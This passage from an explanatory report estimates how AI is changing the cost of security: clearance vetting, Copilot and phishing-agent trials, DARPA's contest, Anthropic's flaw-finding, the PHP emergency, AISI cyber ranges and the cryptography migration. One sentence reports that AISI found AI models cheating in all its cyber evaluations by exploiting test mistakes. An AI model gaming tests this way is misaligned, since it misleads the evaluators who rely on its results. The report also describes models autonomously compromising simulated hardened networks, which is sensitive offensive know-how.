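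Most of the money protects secrets that agencies have accumulated over decades, so spending does not fall when they create fewer new ones. Agencies also differed in how they counted emails and other electronic records. The figures therefore do not show that secrecy became two and a half times as expensive. Cost per cleared employee or per secure computer system might be a better measure, but it still depends on how much protection each receives.

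That protection changed over time. After Chelsea Manning leaked hundreds of thousands of government documents in 2010, the White House ordered agencies to build programmes to detect insiders who might do the same, and Edward Snowden's leaks from the NSA in 2013 increased the pressure to do so. Some of the later spending therefore bought defences agencies had previously lacked. The series cannot separate spending on that improvement from the higher cost of keeping up with attackers, or from waste.

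ISOO stopped publishing the estimates after fiscal 2017, as it overhauled the statistics it collected from agencies and questioned the value of some of its old measures. The longest series therefore ends before AI could have much affected the cost of attack or defence.

### Security clearances and an overdue computer system

Anyone who works with classified information needs a security clearance, and the wait for one is part of the overhead. Czyz (2026) reports in *Personnel Vetting*, GAO testimony to Congress, that first-time Top Secret clearances took longer on average in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2022. In early 2025, agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90 per cent of cases, against a goal of 114. The average for all applicants must be longer, because that figure excludes the slowest tenth.

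The wait for a clearance depends heavily on the size of the queue. In 2018 the government had a backlog of about 725,000 investigations. It cut this to roughly 200,000 by early 2020, partly by hiring investigators and simplifying some checks, so the improvement did not come from experience alone. An AI company that needed government clearances for its staff, instead of private vetting, would join the same queue.

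In 2015, hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The following year, the Defense Department began work on a new computer system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which the government hoped would also speed up vetting. The department expected to finish replacing the old systems in 2019, but it missed that date and several later ones, then paused the project in 2024. It now plans to modernise the old systems instead of replacing them completely, and to finish by the end of fiscal 2027.

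By the end of fiscal 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion on developing NBIS and keeping the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by fiscal 2031. GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because the department has not identified which delays would hold up the whole project. At least 46 per cent of the project's milestones in the government's wider vetting reform slipped between April 2025 and January 2026.

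The agency responsible conducts around 2 million investigations a year, so the further $2.2 billion, spread over seven years, adds about $160 to each one, excluding investigators' salaries. Approving simple cases automatically might recover this cost, but the government has not yet made most of those savings. Part of the cost also results from an attack, since the 2015 theft prompted the replacement.

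The same reform is replacing the clearance checks that investigators repeated every few years with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records all the time and alert officials to possible problems. Alerts that needed review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, partly because agencies enrolled more people. Each alert takes time to review, but it may reveal a risk that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Outsiders could judge whether that time is well spent only if the government published how many alerts led it to withdraw a clearance and how many were false alarms.

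## Experiments and field data: AI-assisted security operations

Companies that monitor their own networks, like the officials who review vetting alerts, receive more alarms than they can check. Larger organisations employ a team for this work, called a security operations centre. Its software collects records of logins, file changes and network traffic, raises an alert when something looks suspicious, and groups related alerts into an incident. In triage, an analyst closes the false alarms and decides which incidents deserve attention. To investigate an incident, analysts may need to work out what an intruder's program does and which accounts the intruder has used. They may respond by disconnecting a computer, deleting malicious files or withdrawing someone's access. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, cite an industry estimate that analysts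 never resolve as many as 67 per cent of incidents.

Finding flaws in software and fixing them are separate tasks. A researcher finds a possible flaw, and somebody reproduces it to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is. The programmers who maintain the software then write a correction, called a patch. Finally, every organisation that uses the software has to install the patch and check that nothing else has stopped working.

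AI now does part of nearly every step in security operations. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes a system that makes millions of recommendations a week on triage, investigation and response. Newer agents search code for flaws, draft patches and close some cases without human involvement. People still do much of the work of confirming flaws and approving and installing patches.

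### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

The best-known experiments tested Security Copilot, an AI assistant that Microsoft sells to security teams. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 security professionals the following winter. Everyone worked in a copy of Microsoft's ordinary security software, and a random half also had Copilot. They dealt with two staged attacks, one using ransomware and one by fraudsters who had taken over an email account.

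| Task | Time saved by professionals | Time saved by novices |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a summary of the incident | 46.2% | 28.5% |
| Answering questions about the incident | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Explaining the attacker's scripts | 10.1% | 22.0% |
| Choosing a response | 26.3% slower | 19.2% |
| All tasks | 23.1% | 25.9% |

Copilot also made professionals 7 per cent more accurate and novices 35 per cent more accurate. The time savings are estimates of how much longer people without Copilot would have needed to reach the same accuracy. The researchers blamed the slower responses on Copilot, which often took more than 20 seconds to open.

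Novices with Copilot finished 5 minutes sooner than novices without it, but believed it had saved them 38 minutes. The gap was small partly because many of the novices without Copilot gave up and guessed. Surveys that ask security staff how much time AI saves them could be wrong by a similar margin.

Microsoft had an interest in a good result and used the trial in a marketing sheet, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*. Edelman and colleagues admit that the tasks closely matched Copilot's abilities. The professionals worked without their usual tools, which probably slowed the group without Copilot. The AI model that graded the summaries counted the key facts in each but did not check for invented ones. A second Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), found gains of about a third in speed and accuracy.

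Bono, Grana and Xu looked for the same effect in real work. They compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not, using 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. From the third month after adoption, the adopters resolved incidents about 30 per cent faster than expected from the comparison group. The effects in the first two months were too small to distinguish from chance, and the later effect was barely statistically significant.

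The delay may mean that teams had to learn to use the tool. But Bono and colleagues point out that staff may have been slow to start using it, and that an organisation with a new security budget might have bought Copilot and hired more analysts at the same time. They measured the hours between an analyst opening an incident and closing it. This doesn't measure the labour spent or whether the analyst made the right decision, so a team could improve the figure by closing cases carelessly.

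### An agent that sorts phishing reports

In 2024, Copilot mainly summarised and advised. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a newer Microsoft agent that makes decisions. Employees at a large company report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. The agent closes the reports it classifies as harmless, so analysts see only the rest.

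Bono randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups. One worked without the agent, one saw its verdicts and explanations, and one received emails in the order the agent set, without knowing that AI had arranged them. Each analyst judged 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Analysts who saw the verdicts and explanations found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those who worked without the agent.

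About 83 per cent of that gain came from skipping the emails the agent had cleared. Only about 12 per cent of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst who read only those would have about an eighth of the work. The figure of 6.5 also reflects an agent that made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono planted false verdicts to simulate a less reliable one. When malicious emails made up a fifth of the queue and the agent caught 80 per cent of them, the gain fell to 3.1 times.

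When the planted error was a malicious email marked as safe, analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed the threat 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts working alone. Bono concludes that people add little by rechecking emails the agent has cleared, and that companies should let the agent close them itself.

That is reasonable for ordinary phishing, and the trial found no significant loss of detection even with the less reliable agent. It is riskier against a state. Spies can buy the same product and adjust a message until the agent clears it, so that no analyst sees it. Libicki and colleagues likewise warned that attackers test their methods against other commercial tools. Bono's sample contained only 11 malicious emails, all from ordinary staff reports, so it cannot show how often such an attack would work.

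For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent more than a year building and using an AI companion inside a working operations centre. The more analysts adapted it to their own needs, the more they trusted its output and the more productive they became. This looks like learning by doing. However, some of the time saved may come from checking less, and Bono's planted errors show why that could be dangerous.

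### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI could both find and fix software flaws. The systems had to work without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a research review of the contest. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of widely used code in which the organisers had planted flaws.

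DARPA reports that the teams found 86 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. These rates come from 54 flaws found and 43 patched across 63 challenges, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides shown at the event, lists 70 planted flaws, which would lower the rates to 77 and 61 per cent. The semifinal used fewer and different pieces of software, which may account for some of the improvement.

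DARPA's most quoted figure is an average cost of $152 per task, where a task could be patching a flaw, demonstrating that one existed, or assessing an automatic bug report. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and AI models and patched 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, which comes to about $6,600 per flaw. A single team would have paid less per flaw, because the seven were searching the same code and their successes overlapped. Neither figure includes the salaries of the people who built the systems.

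The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They supplied patches for 11, all in Java software, but for none of the six in C, the language in which much of the internet's basic software is written. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 more flaws in a follow-up programme with real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Large-scale flaw-finding in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to an early version of its Mythos model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, and its staff considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

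Anthropic concluded that the main limit on security was now how quickly people could check and patch flaws. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, whereas the systems in DARPA's contest took 45 minutes. The flaws were different, but much of the gap is probably the time people need to understand a report, agree on a fix and test it.

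Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
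| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 per cent of what they reviewed, but they had reviewed only a sixth of the total. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports, or 63 per cent, without an outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Skipping the review saves Anthropic labour, but maintainers have to weed out the false alarms themselves.

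The backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, leaving 1,499 outstanding. By November, the number outstanding had tripled to 4,458. Maintainers had patched 532 flaws in a little over five months, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may not know about every patch, some reports are wrong, and maintainers may get faster.

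Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic responds to such criticism that publishing details before users have installed a patch would help attackers. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months and counted more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Of five findings reported in the file-transfer program curl, one was a real vulnerability, one was a harmless bug and three were false alarms.

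A high confirmation rate is compatible with these complaints, because Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the AI was right about the code, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

Repair goes faster when the company that finds a flaw also owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did not have to get a volunteer to read a report first, so part of the delay in open-source repair comes from how people organise the work.

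### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, an open-source programming language that runs around 70 per cent of websites, had contained two serious flaws for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks that could take over a vulnerable web server without a password.

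Fixing the two bugs took far more work than one might expect. According to a report relayed in *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), programmers changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code over roughly ten weeks of secret preparation. Large hosting companies received the patches early. The secret leaked on 20 October. The leak forced the team to release the patches on 21 October, a day ahead of schedule, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026).

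Everyone else then had to act at once. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. Some European governments' websites went offline during the rush.

Every user has to install a patch that only a few people had to write. If 500,000 organisations each spent four hours on the PHP patches, the total was 2 million hours, or more than 1,000 person-years. AI made the flaws easier to find and may have helped to repair them, but each organisation still had to know what was on its own network.

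The attacks were less damaging than many had feared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the release, and that mass activity followed the release. The foundation that supports PHP had no evidence that any attack had succeeded before the flaws became public, or on a patched site. Whittaker saw no initial wave of mass hacking, though he warned that much of the web remained unpatched.

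Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. The record can't show whether it did, because quick patching may be why so little happened.

The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Its director told Reuters (2026), in *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, that AI made programmers more efficient but also increased their workload. The project was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, but the number of reviewers had not grown to match. In May, The PHP Foundation (2026) had announced a grant to set up a security team, so some of the extra work is already funded.

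### Hurried patches and the November outages

A patch can also break the system it is meant to protect. Careful organisations therefore test patches before installing them widely, but testing gives attackers more time to use the flaw. Organisations face this choice more often when flaws are discovered faster. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites the security company Qualys, which counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft dealt with in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. The work of installing patches grows more slowly than the number of flaws, because one update can contain many fixes.

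Many people suspected that rushed security patches had caused that month's run of outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects more varied explanations.

| Organisation | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 November | A hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | A network malfunction |
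| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| NSA | 17 November | Routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused any of them. Officials have connected only the NSA's outage to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after the PHP alert some patched systems did "not come back up" as expected. The affected network carried classified communications, so even an agency with unusually strong security lost a service while patching it. Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for.

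Experts told The Straits Times that hurried patching was probably a major factor in the wider run of failures. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, said that emergency patches often skip full testing and change basic components that everything else depends on. His explanation is plausible, but his company sells automated attack testing, and the evidence does not show how many of the November failures hurried patching caused.

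Organisations could reduce the risk by rushing out patches only for the flaws that matter most. Of about 100,000 flaws published in 2026, 1,363 (1.4 per cent) were known to have been used in real attacks. An ordinary business can patch those first and test the other patches properly. A list of known exploited flaws is less useful to an organisation that expects state attackers, because intelligence services try to keep their best methods off it.

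### When discovery is ten times cheaper

Cheaper discovery can raise total security spending if it leads a company to find and repair many more flaws. Suppose a company spends $10,000 to find each flaw and $5,000 to check, patch, test and deploy the repair. At 100 flaws a year, it spends $1.5 million. If AI cuts the cost of finding a flaw to $1,000 and the cost of repair stays the same, each flaw costs $6,000, and the company spends more than before if it handles over 250 flaws a year.

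| | Flaws repaired | Discovery | Repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Same number of flaws | 100 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Same total budget | 250 | $250,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Same discovery budget | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $6,000,000 |

The cost per flaw falls from $15,000 to $6,000 however many flaws the company finds, but the total cost falls if it finds fewer than 250 and rises if it finds more. If it finds 1,000 but can afford to repair only 100, it ends the year with 900 known flaws unrepaired. Even if discovery were free, the cost per flaw would not fall below $5,000.

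The same improvement cuts an attacker's cost of finding a way in by 90 per cent but the defender's cost per flaw by 60 per cent, because only the defender pays for repair. The company also cannot safely choose the smallest bill in the table if attackers can run a similar search, since finding only 100 flaws would leave hundreds more for them to find.

If AI also cut the repair cost to $500, the company could deal with all 1,000 flaws for the original $1.5 million. AI already drafts patches quickly, and AI-written proofs could reduce the work of checking some of them. Installing the patches will be harder to speed up because each organisation has its own mix of old and new systems.

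### Cost per task and total labour

With AI, analysts summarise incidents faster, sort phishing reports much faster and need far less labour to find flaws. In the trials, accuracy stayed roughly constant or improved, at least for ordinary attacks, so these savings don't come just from less thorough checks.

None of these studies measured whether a whole security team needed fewer hours. If analysts leave as many as two-thirds of incidents unresolved, they will probably spend the time they save on cases that nobody used to examine. The team would stay the same size and protect its employer better. Its budget would not shrink, although any given level of protection against the same attackers would cost less than before.

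Total labour in software repair almost certainly rose during 2026, because maintainers had more reports to read and organisations had more patches to test and install. Some of that work removed flaws that attackers would never have found. But AI also helps attackers find old flaws, so much of the work was probably needed just to keep protection from falling. The constant-protection cost therefore rose even though each task became cheaper.

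### Clearing the stock of old flaws

The extra work may be temporary. A program that nobody changes contains a finite number of flaws, and each good repair permanently reduces that number. Anthropic calls the present an "interim period" and expects that AI will eventually catch most flaws before developers release their software. Maintainers would then have a few years of heavy work followed by a lighter load than before.

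Whether that happens depends on how fast new flaws arrive. Suppose a large collection of software contains 10,000 old flaws, its maintainers repair 2,500 a year, and new code adds 1,000 a year. The backlog shrinks by 1,500 a year and is gone in less than seven years, after which the maintainers need to repair only 1,000 a year. If new code adds 3,000 flaws a year instead, the backlog grows by 500 a year and the workload never falls. AI could raise or lower the rate of new flaws, because it checks code before release but also helps people write much more of it.

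The stock of flaws that need fixing also depends on how capable the available tools are. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 using Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Most of the 271 probably existed already but were too hard for the older model to find. Similarly, the PHP bugs that researchers set aside in 2024 became urgent only when better tools could exploit them. A company that has fixed everything today's best model can find may therefore face another large batch when the next model arrives.

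Mozilla could test this by searching each new version of Firefox with both the same older model and the latest one. If the older model finds fewer flaws each time, repairs are outpacing new mistakes. If the latest model also starts to find fewer, the remaining flaws are running out, and defenders can expect some relief even against attackers with equally good tools.

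## Tests and records of what attackers can do

The faster attackers' tools improve, the less defenders can expect their overhead to fall. Researchers can measure that improvement in a cyber range, a simulated company network on which people or AI models safely practise attacks. The designers set a goal, such as gaining control of one protected part of the network, and record how far the attacker gets, how long the attack takes and what it costs. The defences stay the same from one test to the next, so a series of tests can show how much protection they lose as attackers improve.

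### The AISI cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models on a series of increasingly difficult ranges. One of the first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a small, weakly defended company network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

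AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, including separate areas for office work, administration and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automatic protection software on individual machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers deliberately left no way in, so the models had to find a route that nobody had planned. They found one by running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

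| Tested | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (includes industrial equipment) | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| By 1 December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| By 1 December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
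| By 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI, and the counts for the two Astra models come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra attacked the same network, with the same goal and against the same defences. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which is 64 per cent less time and 61 per cent less money.

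Comparing these costs with April's is much less reliable. AISI gave each April attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, or about $12,500, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million. The token counts are similar, so most of the apparent saving comes from a lower price per token. The $12,500 may also be too high, because AI companies usually charge much less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes. The difference in cost therefore doesn't show that attacks became 74 times cheaper in eight months.

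Other tests also found rapid improvement, but only up to a limit. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives them security problems on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

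Both models did slightly better on the hard problems than on the medium ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult a problem is for AI. The zeros in the last row still suggest that some targets were too difficult.

AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year instead of almost threefold. Later models exceeded that trend.

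These growth rates can't be used directly in the break-even model, in which rising requirements cancel out the gains from learning once they grow by about 11.8 per cent a year. A model that can complete tasks six times as long doesn't force a defender to buy six times as many controls. A single good control may stop attacks of any length, while a small gain in skill may let an attacker past several controls at once.

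### What the ranges leave unknown about high-assurance sites

AISI tested the models under conditions that made the attack easier. It switched off the models' safeguards against helping hackers. Nobody watched Zero Energy for intruders or responded to alarms. AISI also disabled Windows protections that isolate login secrets, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines, so the $168 does not cover all the work AISI had intended to test.

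Zero Energy had no old, forgotten equipment and no real employees to deceive, which made the attack harder than many real ones. AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

A high-assurance site would differ in ways that the test can't capture. At RAND's SL5, model weights sit on an isolated network for most of their life, so an attacker may need a bribed employee or a tampered device before any hacking can begin. A cyber range also has no guards, staff vetting or physical barriers. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other possibilities, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that early tests could not rule out that level. A test on one simulated network provides useful evidence about that threshold,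 but one network is a small sample of hardened systems.

The lack of human defenders matters most, because an attack that lasts many hours gives them time to notice it. Suppose a monitoring team has a 10 per cent chance of catching an intruder in each hour, independently of the other hours. An attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would escape notice about 1 per cent of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's speed, it would escape notice about 20 per cent of the time. To bring that back to 1 per cent, the team would have to raise its hourly chance of detection to about 25 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and real detection depends on what an intruder does as well as how long it takes. But the example shows how faster attacks can raise the cost of maintaining the same level of protection, even if the attacker finds no new way in.

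Test results can also mislead when models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches its goal by exploiting a mistake in the test has shown some skill, but perhaps not the skill needed to break into a real site. AISI could learn more by correcting the setup error, turning the missing Windows protections back on and adding a team of defenders, one change at a time. Comparing success before and after each change would show how much protection it adds against the newest models.

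### The time between disclosure and attack

When a software company announces a flaw and releases a patch, attackers can study both. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, reported that the average time defenders had before attacks started fell from 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days for those exploited in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI models could do much of the work of developing attacks, so other causes must have been important.

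Such averages have serious sampling problems. They include only flaws that someone caught attackers using, which leaves out the quietest state operations. The recorded date is that of the first detected attack, so better monitoring shortens the measured delay even if attackers are no faster. Researchers must also decide how to treat attacks that start before a patch exists, as happened with 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample and with PHP in October 2026.

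Studying recent flaws can also make the delay look shorter than it is. Suppose attackers always exploit half of all flaws 10 days after disclosure and the other half after 400 days. The average measured delay for flaws disclosed five years ago will be 205 days. For flaws disclosed in the past year, it will be 10 days, or 95 per cent lower, because the slower attacks haven't happened yet.

A controlled experiment avoids these problems. Mozilla publishes the code that corrects a flaw in Firefox before the finished update reaches users, so for a time anyone can read about a weakness that most users still have. The research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could exploit this gap. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly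 $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the number of Firefox users at more than 200 million.

The test shows what attackers could do, not how often they do it. Even so, that capability makes waiting to install an update riskier, and installing updates faster is expensive. Suppose an organisation spends $5,000 each time it tests and installs a batch of patches. Monthly batches cost $60,000 a year and weekly ones cost $260,000, although each batch costs the same. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wanted organisations to patch in hours and expose less of their networks to the internet. Fewer exposed systems would mean fewer urgent patches, so reducing exposure could offset part of the cost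 of faster patching.

Records of real attacks began to change only late in 2026. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its evidence comes from incident reports by organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Such reports can overstate a rise if victims have become better at recognising AI or more willing to mention it.

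### How far open-weight models lag behind

Companies such as OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of suspected hackers. Developers lose that control when they release an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The delay between the best closed models and open models of equal ability therefore roughly measures how long defenders have privileged access.

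In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber tests, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two organisations used different tests and models, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

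If the same delay applied to the models that beat Zero Energy, anyone could have a comparable tool by about the middle of 2027. This is uncertain, because AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. A state that trains its own models or steals someone else's does not need to wait for a public release.

The short delay weakens any plan that depends on keeping attack tools away from criminals. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks this is why the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a warning in June. He thinks its agencies no longer believe that anyone can restrict these abilities to benign users.

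### Replacing cryptography

Encryption is one of the mature protections with the lowest overhead. Ordinary computers encrypt web traffic so quickly that almost every website uses encryption. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, so a mathematical discovery can weaken it everywhere at once.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents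 no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) likewise concluded that no general collapse was imminent.

The constant-control cost of the old algorithms did not change that day, since a company can still run them for almost nothing. But the company must now pay to replace them if it wants the protection it thought it had. As noted in the joint statement, the weaknesses had always existed, so some of that protection was never real. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows whether a state had already found the weaknesses.

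Replacing the old algorithms takes a lot of labour. An organisation has to find every program, device and certificate that uses them, update each one, and check that it still works with everything it connects to. Some equipment can't accept new algorithms, so the owner has to buy a new model. The recurring overhead is much smaller. The new algorithms run quickly but require more data to be sent. A signature from a common older algorithm takes up 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of the main new standard takes up 2,420.

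In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the federal government's priority systems to the new standards between 2025 and 2035 would cost $7.1 billion, or about $700 million a year. The estimate was rough and left out national security systems, which have the greatest need for high assurance. Doing the same work in three years would cost about $2.4 billion a year.

Rushing would probably raise the total cost as well. Agencies can save money by waiting until old equipment wears out and buying a compatible replacement. If a device costs $100,000 and should last ten years, replacing it after six wastes $40,000 of useful life. If many organisations rushed at once, they would also push up the fees of the few specialists who can do the work.

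Timetables for moving to post-quantum cryptography had already begun to shrink. In 2022 the White House set a goal of removing as much of the risk from quantum computers as feasible by 2035. On 2 December 2026 the NSA advised an immediate transition. The same day, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) announced that eight large technology companies supported the government's call to migrate as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

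Most of this cost would have arisen without AI, because governments had already planned to replace the old algorithms in response to quantum computers. The discovery added only the extra cost of hurrying. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that this "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes. Organisations are choosing new algorithms now, and a weakness costs much less to deal with before everyone has adopted the flawed design.

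Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No working product depended on HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. If AI later found a similar weakness in one of the adopted standards, organisations would have to migrate again.

How long each generation of cryptography lasts matters as much as the price of a migration. If a company spends $9 million on a migration that lasts 30 years, it pays $300,000 for each year of protection. If the new algorithms last only ten years, it pays $900,000. Experience could make later migrations less expensive. A company that now makes a full list of its cryptography, and redesigns its software so that engineers can swap algorithms easily, might complete the next migration for a third of the price. If that migration also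 lasted ten years, the yearly cost would return to $300,000.

### Defenders' early access to the same tools

The test results show that attacks are getting cheaper, but defenders can use AI too, often before attackers can. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported on an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's more hopeful claim that AI already gives defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years". Several signatories sell the AI they recommend, but Project Glasswing did give defenders a strong model before its general release. The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses also told the US government before the public.

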